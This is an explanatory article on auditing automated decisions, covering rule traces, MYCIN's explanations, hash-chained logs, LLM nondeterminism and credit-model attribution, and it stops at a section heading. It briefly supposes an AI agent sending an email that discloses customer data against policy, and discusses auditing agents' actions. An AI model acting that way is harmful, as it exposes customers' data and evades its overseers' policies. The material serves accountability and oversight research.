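# Auditability as a Safety Criterion: When Traceable Rules Are Preferable to Repeatable Automated Decisions

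## What does it mean for an automated decision to be auditable?

An automated decision system is auditable if a reviewer can establish from records how it reached a decision and whether that decision was proper. An automated decision is one that a computer system makes by itself or that a person makes based on a computer's output. Banks use such systems to grant or refuse credit, and public bodies use them for welfare, housing and immigration. Some systems follow rules that people have written. Others use machine learning, in which a program fits a mathematical model to past data and nobody writes down the steps that lead from an application to a decision.

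*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a paper on audits of the software that crime laboratories use to interpret DNA samples, defines an audit roughly as an independent assessment of something against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws its account of accountability from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. An actor must explain its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, which can question the explanation and impose consequences. On this view, if a bank uses a computer program to make decisions, the bank is accountable rather than the program, and the program's records are part of what the bank has to show.

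*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, which is the goal, from auditability, the property of a system that makes the goal reachable, and auditing, the work of reconstructing what happened. The paper is about AI agents, programs in which a language model (a neural network that produces text) takes actions such as querying a database or sending an email, but the same distinctions apply to a loan system.

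### Rules, facts and four questions

A rule is an explicit if-then statement that an identifiable author wrote or approved and that a system executes. In a draft standard for exchanging rules between programs, W3C (2009), which sets web standards, gives each rule a condition (the "if" part) and one or more actions (the "then" part), which can add, change or withdraw facts. A fact is a recorded item of data about the case, with its source and time. In lecture slides, Brachman and Levesque (2005) describe this kind of program as repeating a cycle in which it finds every rule whose conditions the current facts satisfy, chooses which to run, and runs them. Each run of a rule is called a rule firing. A trace records the firings that led to a decision, along with the rule versions and the facts, and a program can write one as it runs.

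With these terms a reviewer can put four questions to any automated decision:

- Can someone repeat it, by giving the same input to the same version of the system and getting the same output?
- Did the system record it?
- Can a reviewer trace it to the rule that fired, the facts that the rule tested, and the people responsible for both?
- Can anyone justify the rule, meaning give a reason why it is right or lawful?

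Suppose a nurse applies for a car loan and the lender's system refuses her. The staff enter the application again and get the same refusal, so the decision is repeatable. This rules out a random glitch but little else, because a system that refused people for an arbitrary reason, such as being born on a Tuesday, would also give the same result each time.

The lender also has a log entry with the date, the model version, a score of 0.31 and the word "refused", so the decision is recorded. A reviewer can prove that the refusal happened, but can't tell which of the nurse's circumstances led to it.

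Now suppose the lender had used rules, and the log showed that it applied version 3 of rule 12, which refuses applicants whose monthly debt payments exceed 40% of their monthly income. The nurse's payments were €900 and her recorded income was €2,000, so her ratio was 45%. The income figure came from a payroll file for March, and a named credit manager had approved the rule. This decision is traceable, and the trace is useful because it identifies the March payroll file as the source of the income figure. The nurse took unpaid leave that month. She normally earns €3,000, which would make her ratio 30%.

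None of this explains why the limit is 40%. The manager may have figures on defaults that support it, or he may have copied it from the mortgage department. The trace establishes that the rule fired, but the justification for the rule has to come from somewhere else.

A committee can record its judgment and the grounds for it, even though nobody could rerun the committee. Brandes (2026) allows for such cases in *Record Sufficiency*, where a good decision record lets a reader either derive the decision again or see exactly why that is impossible.

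### Passing one question and failing the next

An automated decision can be repeated without being understood. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained small neural networks on two control tasks, logged every step, and built a checker that re-executes the logged actions exactly. A successful replay verifies that the record matches what ran, but it doesn't show why the network acted as it did. Liu adds that it also can't establish that the recorder was honest.

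Liu also inferred if-then rules from the logs, but the networks never executed those rules. They are a post-hoc explanation, an account that a separate process produces after the decision. Such rules can look tidy but predict very little. The rule sets of separately trained networks overlapped substantially (0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1), yet in new situations the networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, no better than chance.

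There is a similar gap between recording a decision and being able to trace it. *Brain API* (2026), a paper on a control layer for AI agents, lists six questions that an auditor might ask afterward and have to answer from the record alone. An ordinary log of which requests a checker let through was enough to answer two of them, while the paper's fuller decision record was enough to answer all six. Because the questions and the fuller record both come from the paper, the result mostly illustrates what an ordinary log leaves out.

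The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict a user's content. Brandes examined 25 published statements from 25 platforms and found that in 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding; under a stricter reading, the count is 24. The sample is small, but the law requires these records specifically to give reasons. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) also describes a technical obstacle. Machine-learning tools log what the model did, rule engines log the rules, and infrastructure tools log the health of the system, so no single log shows how the decision was made.

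A complete trace can also be false. Brandes defines four mechanical checks on decision records and shows that a false record can pass all of them, since a program that reads only the record has nothing to compare it with. Someone has to open the nurse's file to check whether it listed €2,000.

*Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), a study of public submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions, distinguishes explaining an outcome from justifying the decision. In *From Traceability to Justifiability*, Azarang (2026) draws a sharper distinction for software releases, separating the questions of where a thing came from (provenance), how things relate (traceability), and whether the evidence available at the time warranted the release (justifiability). Only the last question can be answered "no". Azarang describes an automated pipeline that approved a release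 based on fourteen evidence records, all with an empty identity field. This test is narrower than asking whether a lending rule is lawful, but in both cases a reviewer can trace every step of a decision and still have no grounds for approving the outcome.

### Where the definitions disagree

Writers use overlapping words for rather different things. *Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) has one of the widest definitions of traceability, which includes establishing how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose, and connecting those records to the goals of governance. Under this definition, the nurse's lender would need the history of rule 12 as well as the record that it fired. Kroll's traceability therefore includes part of what falls under justification in the four questions.

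Cobbe and colleagues prefer the term reviewability, which they take from English administrative law. A court reviewing a public body's decision generally examines whether the process was proper, not whether the outcome was right. It may check, for example, that the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, and didn't hand the decision to someone else. Reviewing automated systems in this way calls for records at four stages: commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. The records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to their readers. Cobbe and colleagues warn against logging everything, because too much information can hide a problem, just as secrecy can.

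Decision provenance follows the data instead. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2019) define it as information about the chain of inputs to a decision and the decision's effects, across every system and organisation involved. They worry that a faulty sensor in one company's system can cause bad decisions in another's without anyone being able to see the connection. The nurse's payroll file is a small example of this.

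*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability from the auditor's side, as the ability to obtain accurate and relevant material for answering concrete questions. By this definition, the same logs can make a system auditable for the lender's own staff but not for the nurse's lawyer, who can't get access to them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) treats auditability as a property of the system and the organisation around it, which a system can have even if its workings aren't transparent or explainable. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) counts an evaluation as traceable if a reviewer can identify the model version, data, metrics and thresholds behind it, a test that a neural network could easily pass even if nobody can follow its individual decisions.

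Researchers disagree about whether a reviewer needs the reasoning inside a decision or only good records around it, and this disagreement matters most for choosing between rules and learned models. Cobbe and colleagues argue that courts could review much automated decision-making without an explanation of the model, by examining the factors its designers chose, the data they trained it on and the inputs to the particular case. This is convincing for questions about process. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) also supports it, arguing that the source of an error sometimes lies outside the model's internal logic, and that other information, such as the model's uncertainty, can help a person contest a decision.

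The nurse's case partly supports them, since the mistake was in her payroll file and a plain list of inputs would have included it. But she knew to check her income because of the rule, and she couldn't have worked that out from a list of sixty inputs. It is therefore useful to define traceability fairly narrowly, as the ability to trace a decision back to the rules, the facts and the people responsible for them, and to ask about justification separately. Merging the two makes it harder to describe the fairly common case of a perfectly traceable decision that follows a bad rule.

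### One decision and many decisions

Auditing a single decision requires different evidence from auditing a system's results over thousands of decisions. In one project that Waltersdorfer and colleagues describe, software extracts key information from environmental permits. The legal analysts wanted to know whether a given run had succeeded, while the system's operators wanted the average confidence for each type of information over time.

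Neither kind of audit can replace the other. Every refusal under rule 12 might trace to correct facts while the rule turns away part-time workers at twice the rate of everyone else, and a reviewer would see that only by comparing many cases. Verma and colleagues cite an audit that did this, in which the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending. Conversely, a lender can have excellent overall figures and still have refused one nurse because it used the wrong month's pay. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* likewise says that what justifies using a model on a whole population may be quite different from what one person needs to understand a decision about her.

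Audits can also examine levels above these. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a scheme with separate audits of the application, the model and the organisation's governance, where the evidence includes who approved a deployment and which risks they waived. Readers therefore learn little from the statement that a system "has passed an audit" unless they know which level the auditors examined.

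### Auditability as a safety criterion

Auditability concerns what people can do after an automated system makes a harmful decision, whereas most safety work tries to make such decisions less likely. Nian and colleagues argue that agents that act in the world need a safety guarantee that neither alignment (making a system pursue its developers' intended goals) nor testing before release can provide. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email disclosing something it shouldn't. The next day, people need to know what happened, whether it broke a policy and who was responsible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise lists auditability as a principle for agents, requiring that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify their actions during and after execution.

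In the nurse's case, a reviewer can use the trace to detect the error, because €2,000 isn't her income, and to locate its cause in the payroll file rather than in the rule. The lender can correct her case by running the rule on the right figure. It can then repair the system by searching for other refusals in which rule 12 fired on a month of unpaid leave and by changing how it imports pay data. It can also assign responsibility, though Singh and colleagues note that such records can also show that an operator acted properly. If the lender had only a score of 0.31, most of these steps would need a new investigation.

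Nian and colleagues studied policies that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires the user's approval". They prove that if no relevant entry in the log contains a field that the policy depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many events it holds. Keeping better records added little delay in their tests, where checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record took a median of 8.3 extra milliseconds.

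The main objection is that a record prevents no harm unless somebody reads it and can act on it. By then, the agent has already taken the recorded action, such as sending an email. There is decent evidence that reading records and acting on them often go wrong. Birhane, Steed and Ojewale (2024), in *AI auditing*, found that only some AI audit studies led to the desired accountability outcomes. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* describes "audit washing", in which an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system. It also cites research on New York City's law on hiring software, under which an audit may comply without fully assessing bias.

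*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 practitioners who build, manage or use algorithmic systems. About 65% reported that their organisations kept records to verify that a system worked or to find faults, but only 11% had ever received an outside query or challenge about their records. Twenty-three reported that employees had tried to evade record-keeping or push back against it, and one described colleagues changing data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. These are self-reports from an online panel, so the percentages are rough.

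The objection is right that auditability isn't enough, but records are still useful, sometimes even before anyone reads them. Singh and colleagues point out that a system can use provenance data while it runs, for instance to block a flow of data that policy forbids. Audits also sometimes have consequences. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) gives the example of the UK's data protection regulator fining TikTok over its use of children's data. Even a regulator with that power needs records to examine, and so does a loan officer with the authority to reopen the nurse's case. If the lender kept only the score, the officer can rerun the application but will get the same refusal each time.

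## How does a rule-based system record why it decided?

A rule-based system reaches a decision in separate steps, each of which tests identifiable facts against an identifiable rule. The system can record the rule and facts at each step as the reasons for its decision. A model that computes a score also works in steps, but these are additions and multiplications that nobody wrote as reasons.

### The rule cycle

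Davis and King, in *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, divide such a system into a set of rules, a store of facts, and an interpreter, which is the program that applies the rules to the facts. The interpreter repeats a short loop:

1. It compares the conditions of the rules with the current facts and collects the rules that match. This collection is the conflict set.
2. If several rules match, it chooses one.
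3. It fires that rule, which usually adds a conclusion to the facts.
4. It starts again, because the new fact may satisfy rules that didn't match before.

In Brachman and Levesque's version the loop stops when no rule fires.

Davis and King list five ways for a system to choose among matching rules: it can rank the rules in a fixed order, rank the facts they match, prefer the most specific rule, follow a network of precedence between rules, or prefer whatever it used or updated most recently. Some systems avoid the choice. MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics, generally ran every relevant rule, because its rules supplied uncertain evidence and its designers wanted it to consider all the possibilities.

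A pure rule-based system has no memory except its store of facts. Its next step depends only on the rules and the current facts, whereas an ordinary program's next step also depends on its place in the code. A reviewer who has the rules and the facts at any moment can therefore work out why a rule was able to fire. Programmers can make this harder by using arbitrary symbols to link rules. Davis and King describe rule sets in which one rule adds a symbol such as A00124 solely to trigger another particular rule. Even a complete trace of such a system could make no sense to a reviewer.

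The loop above reasons forward from facts to their consequences, but a system can also reason backward from a goal. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter by the program's developers, gives the example of two rules, "if A, then B" and "if B, then C". A forward system starts with the fact A and concludes B, then C. A backward system starts with the goal of finding out about C, works back through B to A, and asks the user whether A is true. Both reach C using the same rules and the same fact, but a record of backward reasoning also contains the purpose of each step.

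### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

MYCIN worked mostly backward from goals, such as identifying the organism behind an infection, and prompted the physician for the data its rules required. The physician could type WHY instead of answering.

In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the record MYCIN kept of its reasoning, which they call a history tree. Each node is a goal, and it lists the question MYCIN asked or the rules it tried, whether each rule succeeded, and why any failed. When a rule needed a fact MYCIN didn't yet have, finding that fact became a new goal underneath the rule.

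In a sample session, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The physician types WHY, and MYCIN goes up one level in the tree and prints rule 37. Three of the rule's conditions already hold: the organism is gram-negative (it reacts in a certain way to a laboratory stain), it is rod-shaped, and it can live with or without oxygen. If the patient caught the infection outside hospital, there is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8 out of 1, that the organism belongs to the enterobacteriaceae family. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN goes up another level, to rule 3, which uses the family to identify the organism.

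HOW goes down the tree instead. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, the program cites rule 27. When the physician asks the same about the stain, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question. This second answer is useful to an auditor because it shows that the fact was entered by a person rather than inferred by the program.

MYCIN's explanations showed the rules it had actually used, rather than reasons constructed afterward. Its developers wrote the rules from 60 standard components, each with an English template, so the program could translate any rule into English without a separately written explanation. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the explanation feature began as a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team was then influenced by a 1973 essay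 by Gorry, who had worked on a program for diagnosing kidney failure. He wanted programs to identify the steps in a deduction and the facts behind it, so that an expert could correct them.

The record had gaps wherever MYCIN used ordinary code instead of rules. Davis and King mention one function that inferred the presence of organisms no culture had recovered. The inference took several steps, but the rest of the system couldn't inspect them. Clancey later criticised a different gap, the missing medical reasons behind the rules.

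### A worked example

The following case is illustrative. A hospital's medication system has two rules:

- R1: If the patient's potassium is below 3.5 mmol/L, then the patient has low potassium.
- R2: If the patient has low potassium and there is an order for digoxin, then hold the order.

Digoxin is a heart drug, and low potassium makes it more toxic. One morning a potassium value of 3.1 arrives for a patient with a digoxin order, and the system holds the order. It writes this trace:

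| Entry | Time | Event | Rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 08:40 | New fact F1: active digoxin order | Prescriber's entry in the order system |
| 2 | 09:12 | New fact F2: potassium 3.1 mmol/L | Laboratory sample 4471, drawn at 08:05 |
| 3 | 09:12 | R1, version 2, fires and adds F3: low potassium | F2 |
| 4 | 09:12 | R2, version 5, fires and adds F4: hold the digoxin order | F1 and F3 |

A pharmacist doubts the hold because the patient's potassium was normal the day before, and reads the trace from the bottom up. R2 needs a digoxin order and low potassium, and the trace contains both, so R2 fired correctly. The low potassium came from R1, which fires when the value is below 3.5. The recorded value was 3.1, so R1 fired correctly too. The pharmacist then checks the two facts that came from outside the system. The digoxin order is genuine, but sample 4471 is labeled with another patient's name.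 Somebody mixed up the charts, and this patient's real value is 4.1.

The pharmacist can confirm the diagnosis by rerunning the rules with 4.1. R1 doesn't fire, so F3 never appears, R2 doesn't fire either, and the order goes ahead. Changing that one fact removes the hold, so the hospital should correct the chart and leave the rules alone.

Suppose instead that the charts were fine but someone had mistyped the limit in R1 as 5.3. A correct potassium value of 4.1 would then also lead to a hold, and the prescriber would see the same message. The trace would contain the correct value and the wrong limit, and the hospital would have to fix the rule. Without a trace, the prescriber can't tell these two situations apart.

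The trace doesn't mark the value of 3.1 as false, but the pharmacist can use it to find which label to check. The mix-up may also have affected a second patient, whose potassium really is 3.1. If his chart now has the value 4.1 and he takes digoxin, the system should have held his order and didn't. His trace would show no firing of R1, which is much easier to overlook than a mistaken firing.

### What the record must hold

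A reviewer of the digoxin case needs the text and version of each rule, the source and time of each fact, the order in which the system resolved competing rules, any defaults it used for missing data, and any overrides.

The rule's text matters because hospitals set different limits. *Implementation and evaluation of a nurse-centered computerized potassium regulation protocol* gives a normal range of 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L, but the algorithm it describes treated values below 3.8 as low. The algorithm also lowered its target range by 0.2 for patients with poor kidney function. A value of 3.6 would generally be low under that algorithm but normal under R1. If the log contains only "low-potassium rule", nobody can check the decision after someone edits the limit.

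Some formats store a rule's source and purpose in the rule itself. According to *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval*, each module in Arden Syntax, a standard for sharing medical rules, has slots for its author, version, purpose and citations. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) goes further in its design for a system that checks proposed actions in patient care, such as sending a referral. Every rule has a permanent identifier, a version, an accountable owner, named approvers and tests that it must pass. The record also identifies the exact software build that evaluated the rule. Named approvers are also useful if a language model drafted the rule.

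The system should record at least two times for each fact, when someone made the measurement and when the system received it, because an accurate value can be out of date. Wu and colleagues freeze the facts in a time-stamped snapshot before the system evaluates anything, so a reviewer can judge the decision by the information available then. In the digoxin case, the chart shows a potassium value of 4.1 after the correction, and a reviewer who looked only at the chart would not understand the hold.

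The order in which competing rules fire is easy to leave out of the record. Suppose the hospital adds R3, which continues any digoxin order that a cardiologist has marked as essential. For some patients both R2 and R3 match, and the outcome can depend on which fires first. CLIPS, a tool for building rule-based systems, keeps the matching rules on a list and repeatedly runs the one at the top. According to *Conflict Resolution Strategies*, a page of the CLIPS manual, rules with a higher priority go above the others, and one of seven strategies, including a random one, orders rules of equal priority. If a single new fact activates two rules and neither priority nor strategy separates them, their order is arbitrary and depends on how CLIPS is implemented. The same rules and facts could therefore lead to a hold in one version of the software and not in another, and only a log of the order would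 explain the difference.

A default value can look like a measurement in the trace. If the potassium result is missing and the system assumes 4.0, R1 doesn't fire, and the trace looks the same as that of a patient with a normal result unless it marks the value as assumed. MYCIN included some missing facts in its reasoning. The first condition of its rule 184, for example, was that the category of the organism was not known. Wu and colleagues take a stricter approach, in which the system can't approve an action while there is unresolved uncertainty. But none of the cases in their bench tests reached approval, partly because the patient records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact information.

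Finally, a physician may decide to give the digoxin despite R2. If the log contains only rule firings, it will end with "hold the order" even though the patient received the drug. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* proposes that records of approvals and waivers include who made the decision, why, what it applies to and any limits on it. The same information would suit an override. Overrides are also evidence about the rules. In Wu and colleagues' design, if staff override the system too often, the hospital tests a new threshold without letting it affect care, and clinicians review it before it takes effect.

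### Rules that did not fire

If the nurse asks why she was refused, her lender can answer briefly by naming rule 12 and the facts it tested. But suppose the lender had only four rules, each approving a certain kind of applicant, and refused everyone else. No rule would have fired in her case, so a log of rule firings would be empty, and her question would become why she was not approved.

Explaining why a rule-based system didn't approve a loan is harder than explaining why it did. An approval needs only one rule whose conditions all hold, whereas a failure to approve means that every rule had at least one condition that didn't hold. If a lender has four approval rules with three conditions each, it may have to go through all twelve conditions to give a full answer. Some of those conditions may be conclusions of other rules, and then the lender has to check the conditions of those rules too.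 It also needs the complete list of rules in force on the day of the decision, because the answer is wrong if it misses a rule that should have approved the applicant.

MYCIN could explain why it had not reached a particular conclusion. According to Scott and colleagues, it found every rule that could have led to the conclusion, then looked up why each had failed. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it found only rule 33, which required the organism to be round. The user then asked why the organism wasn't round, and MYCIN answered that the organism was definitely a rod.

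One user asked whether MYCIN had obtained a patient's blood count. It hadn't, because only rule 109 used the blood count, and that rule helped decide whether the organism was a contaminant, which MYCIN had never needed to determine. When the user asked why not, the program listed the six rules that used whether the organism was a contaminant, including rule 109, and reported that none had succeeded. It could answer because it kept a list of the rules that used each type of fact and a list of the rules that could establish it, and because its history tree included failed rules.

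Even with a complete answer, the nurse may not know what to do. One approval rule might require €200 more in monthly income, and another might require two more years in her job. Both explanations are true, but the log can't show which change is more realistic for her.

Rules that wrongly fail to fire are also hard to detect. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions in hospital alert systems, including alerts that should have appeared and didn't. Someone interrupted by a false alert may report it, but a missing alert doesn't show up on the screen or in the log. To find one, a hospital has to rerun the rules on old cases and look for patients who should have triggered them, such as the second patient in the digoxin example.

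### Re-running a trace

An auditor can check a trace by rerunning the same interpreter on the stored facts and recorded rule versions, then comparing the new trace with the old one. If R1 and R2 fire in the same order and add the same facts, the record is consistent with the rules. If the traces differ, someone may have altered the record or used the wrong version of a rule, or the decision may have depended on something the system didn't log, such as a default or an arbitrary ordering.

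This check reveals more about rule-based systems than about neural networks, where a replay like Liu's confirms the actions but doesn't give the reasons. In a rule-based system, the rules that ran are the reasons, so running them again reproduces both the reasoning and the result. The check doesn't test whether the facts are correct, so the digoxin trace would pass with a potassium value of 3.1 even if that value were wrong.

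Stored cases are also useful for testing rule changes. Wu and colleagues require reviewers to test each change on past cases and look for actions it would newly allow or block. For example, before raising the limit in R1 to 3.8, the hospital could count how many more of last month's digoxin orders the rule would have held.

Wu and colleagues also introduced five kinds of fault into proposals, such as citing a nonexistent policy or relying on an outdated snapshot of the patient's data, to test whether their system would catch them. With synthetic patient records, the system caught four of the kinds in 99–100% of cases. The figure for the fifth, a missing prerequisite, was only 56.5%, because the unaltered records used as controls already lacked some of the required documents. The researchers derived the faults from the system's own checks, so the results show that the checks work as designed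 but are weak evidence of how many real errors they would catch.

### Detecting changes to the log

Re-running a trace won't reveal every change to it. An employee could try to hide the mix-up by replacing sample number 4471 in the log with the number of a sample that came from this patient. R1 and R2 don't test the sample number, so they would fire as before.

A hash chain can expose this kind of edit. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the text produces a completely different one. In the design that Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, describes, the program calculates a fingerprint for each log entry from the entry's content, its position in the log and the fingerprint of the entry before it:

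hᵢ = SHA-256(content of entry i, i, hᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If the employee edits entry 2 of the digoxin trace, its content no longer matches its stored fingerprint. If he replaces the fingerprint as well, entry 3 no longer matches, because it contains the old fingerprint of entry 2. To hide the change, he would have to recalculate every later entry. The verifier in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* recalculates the chain from the start and reports the position of the first mismatch.

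Nakrani edited, reordered, deleted and inserted entries in 2,000 randomised trials, and the check detected the change every time. Detection follows from the mathematics of the chain, so the trials mainly confirm that the code works. The chain adds little time. Recording an entry took about 22 microseconds with the chain and 0.24 without it, and checking 100,000 entries took 1.2 seconds.

Because the log is chained, the hospital should correct mistakes by adding new entries instead of editing old ones. If the 3.1 in entry 2 should have been 4.1, the hospital should add an entry with the right value, the time and the name of the person who found the error. Leaving entry 2 unchanged keeps the value that caused the hold in the log.

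Nakrani assumes that the system recorded events accurately, but a chain protects false entries as well as true ones. Someone who controls the storage can also change an entry and recalculate the whole chain, or delete the most recent entries and leave a shorter chain that still passes the check. Wu and colleagues therefore call for storage that nobody can overwrite, a read-only copy for the hospital's oversight staff, and regular publication of the latest fingerprint to an outside witness. If an insider then rewrote older entries, the chain would no longer match the witness's fingerprint. That fingerprint doesn't cover entries made since the last publication, so a hospital that publishes once a day relies on the other two safeguards for up to a day's worth of decisions.

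## Why is getting the same answer twice not enough?

A hash chain protects whatever a system recorded, even if the record contains no reasons. Suppose the nurse's lender stores her sixty inputs, the model version and the score of 0.31 in a hash chain, and an auditor reruns the model. The score will be 0.31 again, because a trained neural network combines the inputs with the same fixed numbers each time. Rerunning the model checks the arithmetic but doesn't explain why the lender refused her.

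Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes replaying a decision from evaluating it. A replay needs only the model and the inputs, but an evaluation also needs evidence about whether the right data was available, whether the model suited the purpose and whether someone should have overridden the decision. In one of his examples, a fraud-detection system sends transactions that score 0.75 or more to a reviewer. A transaction that scores 0.72 goes through and turns out to be fraudulent. A replay will return 0.72 again, but the investigators need to know whether the model scored the transaction badly or whether 0.75 was the wrong threshold for that kind of transaction.

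A replay also repeats any error in the stored inputs. Solozobov describes a transaction that would score 0.85 on correct data but scores 0.62 because the data is out of date. The log contains the old data, so every replay gives 0.62 and the record looks like that of an ordinary low-risk payment. Rules can also be applied to wrong inputs, as with the mislabeled potassium sample, but in that case the pharmacist could see from the trace which fact to check. Errors in reasoning can be just as repeatable, as when a language model makes the same mistake each time it applies a rule with nested exceptions.

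Solozobov treats opacity and non-determinism as independent properties. A credit-scoring network is usually repeatable but hard to interpret. Conversely, if CLIPS orders competing rules at random and logs the order, a second run may give a different result, but a reviewer can still trace each decision completely.

### Why language models vary at temperature zero

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every possible next token, and the software normally picks one at random, favouring high scores. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, so the same question should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often varies.

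The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it first subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1.

In September 2025, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, showed that the order of the additions varies mainly because the batch size does. A server processes many users' requests together, and its software chooses the order partly by how many requests there are. Many engineers had assumed the cause was parallel processors finishing at unpredictable times, but repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave identical results. Sending the entire batch again would produce the same answers, but users can't control which other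 requests are processed with theirs.

The researchers asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers rewrote the software so that the order of additions didn't depend on the batch, all 1,000 responses were identical. Fixing the random seed, a common attempted remedy, doesn't achieve this. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a seed controls only the random choice of tokens.

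Such changes happen where the top two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran a small model on the same text alone and in a batch of 32. The top token changed at only 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), and each time the gap between the two leading scores was under 0.05. But one changed token can change the rest of an answer. On school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two settings. Extra training to widen the gaps cut this to 38.1% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

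They also found that a test can easily miss the problem. With 512-token inputs, none of the batch sizes they tried affected one model, but with 384-token inputs, batches of 8 and 16 changed the gap at about 54% of steps. A lender that tested only 512-token applications would wrongly conclude that its system was repeatable.

Making the answers repeatable slows the system down. Thinking Machines Lab's test workload took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 with the faster of two repeatable versions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request requiring a repeatable answer slowed down every other request in its batch, reducing total output by 56%, and suggests this may be why companies mostly use the technique for debugging and verification. The slowdown is shrinking, though. *CoRun* (2026) gets 15–324% more output than the batch-invariant approach by controlling the shape of the batches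 instead of rewriting all the software.

The fix lets an auditor confirm that a logged answer came from a particular model, but it doesn't record why "Queens" scored higher than "New York City". If the top-scoring birthplace had been wrong, all 1,000 answers would have contained the same error. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that the arithmetic can change with the chip or the software version. A lender might therefore have to preserve the hardware and software as well as the model to replay a three-year-old decision exactly.

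### Dividing a score among its inputs

If a model leaves no reasons behind, a separate program can try to supply them afterward. Feature attribution is the usual method for credit models, and it assigns each input a share of the output. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) derives reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with people who passed. It starts from

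v(S) = f(x_S, r_−S) − f(r)

where f is the model's score, x is the refused applicant, r is the person who passed, and S is the set of inputs taken from x while the rest come from r. The program replaces r's inputs with x's in every possible order and averages the change that each input causes. The average is the input's Shapley value, a concept from game theory.

Suppose the nurse's score depends only on income and time in her job, and higher is better. Anna, who passed, scored 0.80. If we replace Anna's income with the nurse's, her score falls to 0.51. If we then replace her time in the job, it falls to 0.31, which is the nurse's score. In this order, income accounts for 0.29 of the drop and time in the job for 0.20. If we replace time in the job first, the score falls to 0.70, and replacing income then lowers it to 0.31. Averaged over the two orders, income accounts for 0.34 and time in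 the job for 0.15, which add up to the gap of 0.49. The lender tells the nurse that her income was the main reason.

She could instead be compared with Boris, who also passed, with a score of 0.71. He earns little more than her recorded income but has been in his job for twelve years. With her income his score would be 0.65, and with her time in the job it would be 0.40. The same calculation attributes 0.075 to income and 0.325 to time in the job. The nurse now hears that she hasn't worked in her job long enough, and has no reason to look at the payroll file. The model and her application are the same in both cases, and both calculations are correct. The published method averages over several people who passed, which makes the answer less erratic, but somebody still has to choose those people and their weights. The method also doesn't check whether the mixed applicants it creates are realistic.

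Different explanation methods can also disagree about the same decision. Two popular tools are SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input and fits a simple model to the resulting outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods in which the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It also argues that many of these methods compute different quantities and shouldn't be expected to agree. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help an applicant who receives a single ranking and doesn't know which quantity it measures.

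Methods for explaining credit models can disagree. In *XALIGN* (2026), two methods gave several middle and older age groups a negative effect, while a third found almost no effect. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared rankings of inputs across a whole set of loans rather than for one applicant. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs, but LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh.

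LIME and one version of SHAP use random samples, so running them again on an unchanged input gives somewhat different shares, as *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) points out. Other versions are exactly repeatable, but that doesn't settle which explanation to believe. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) ran one such version ten times on the same input and found no variation. But when it compared pairs of models that made equivalent predictions, 76.8% of the pairs differed on at least one of the three most important inputs. Each explanation may describe its own model correctly, but the reason an applicant receives could still depend on which of two equally good models the lender bought.

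### Whether written reasoning gives the real reasons

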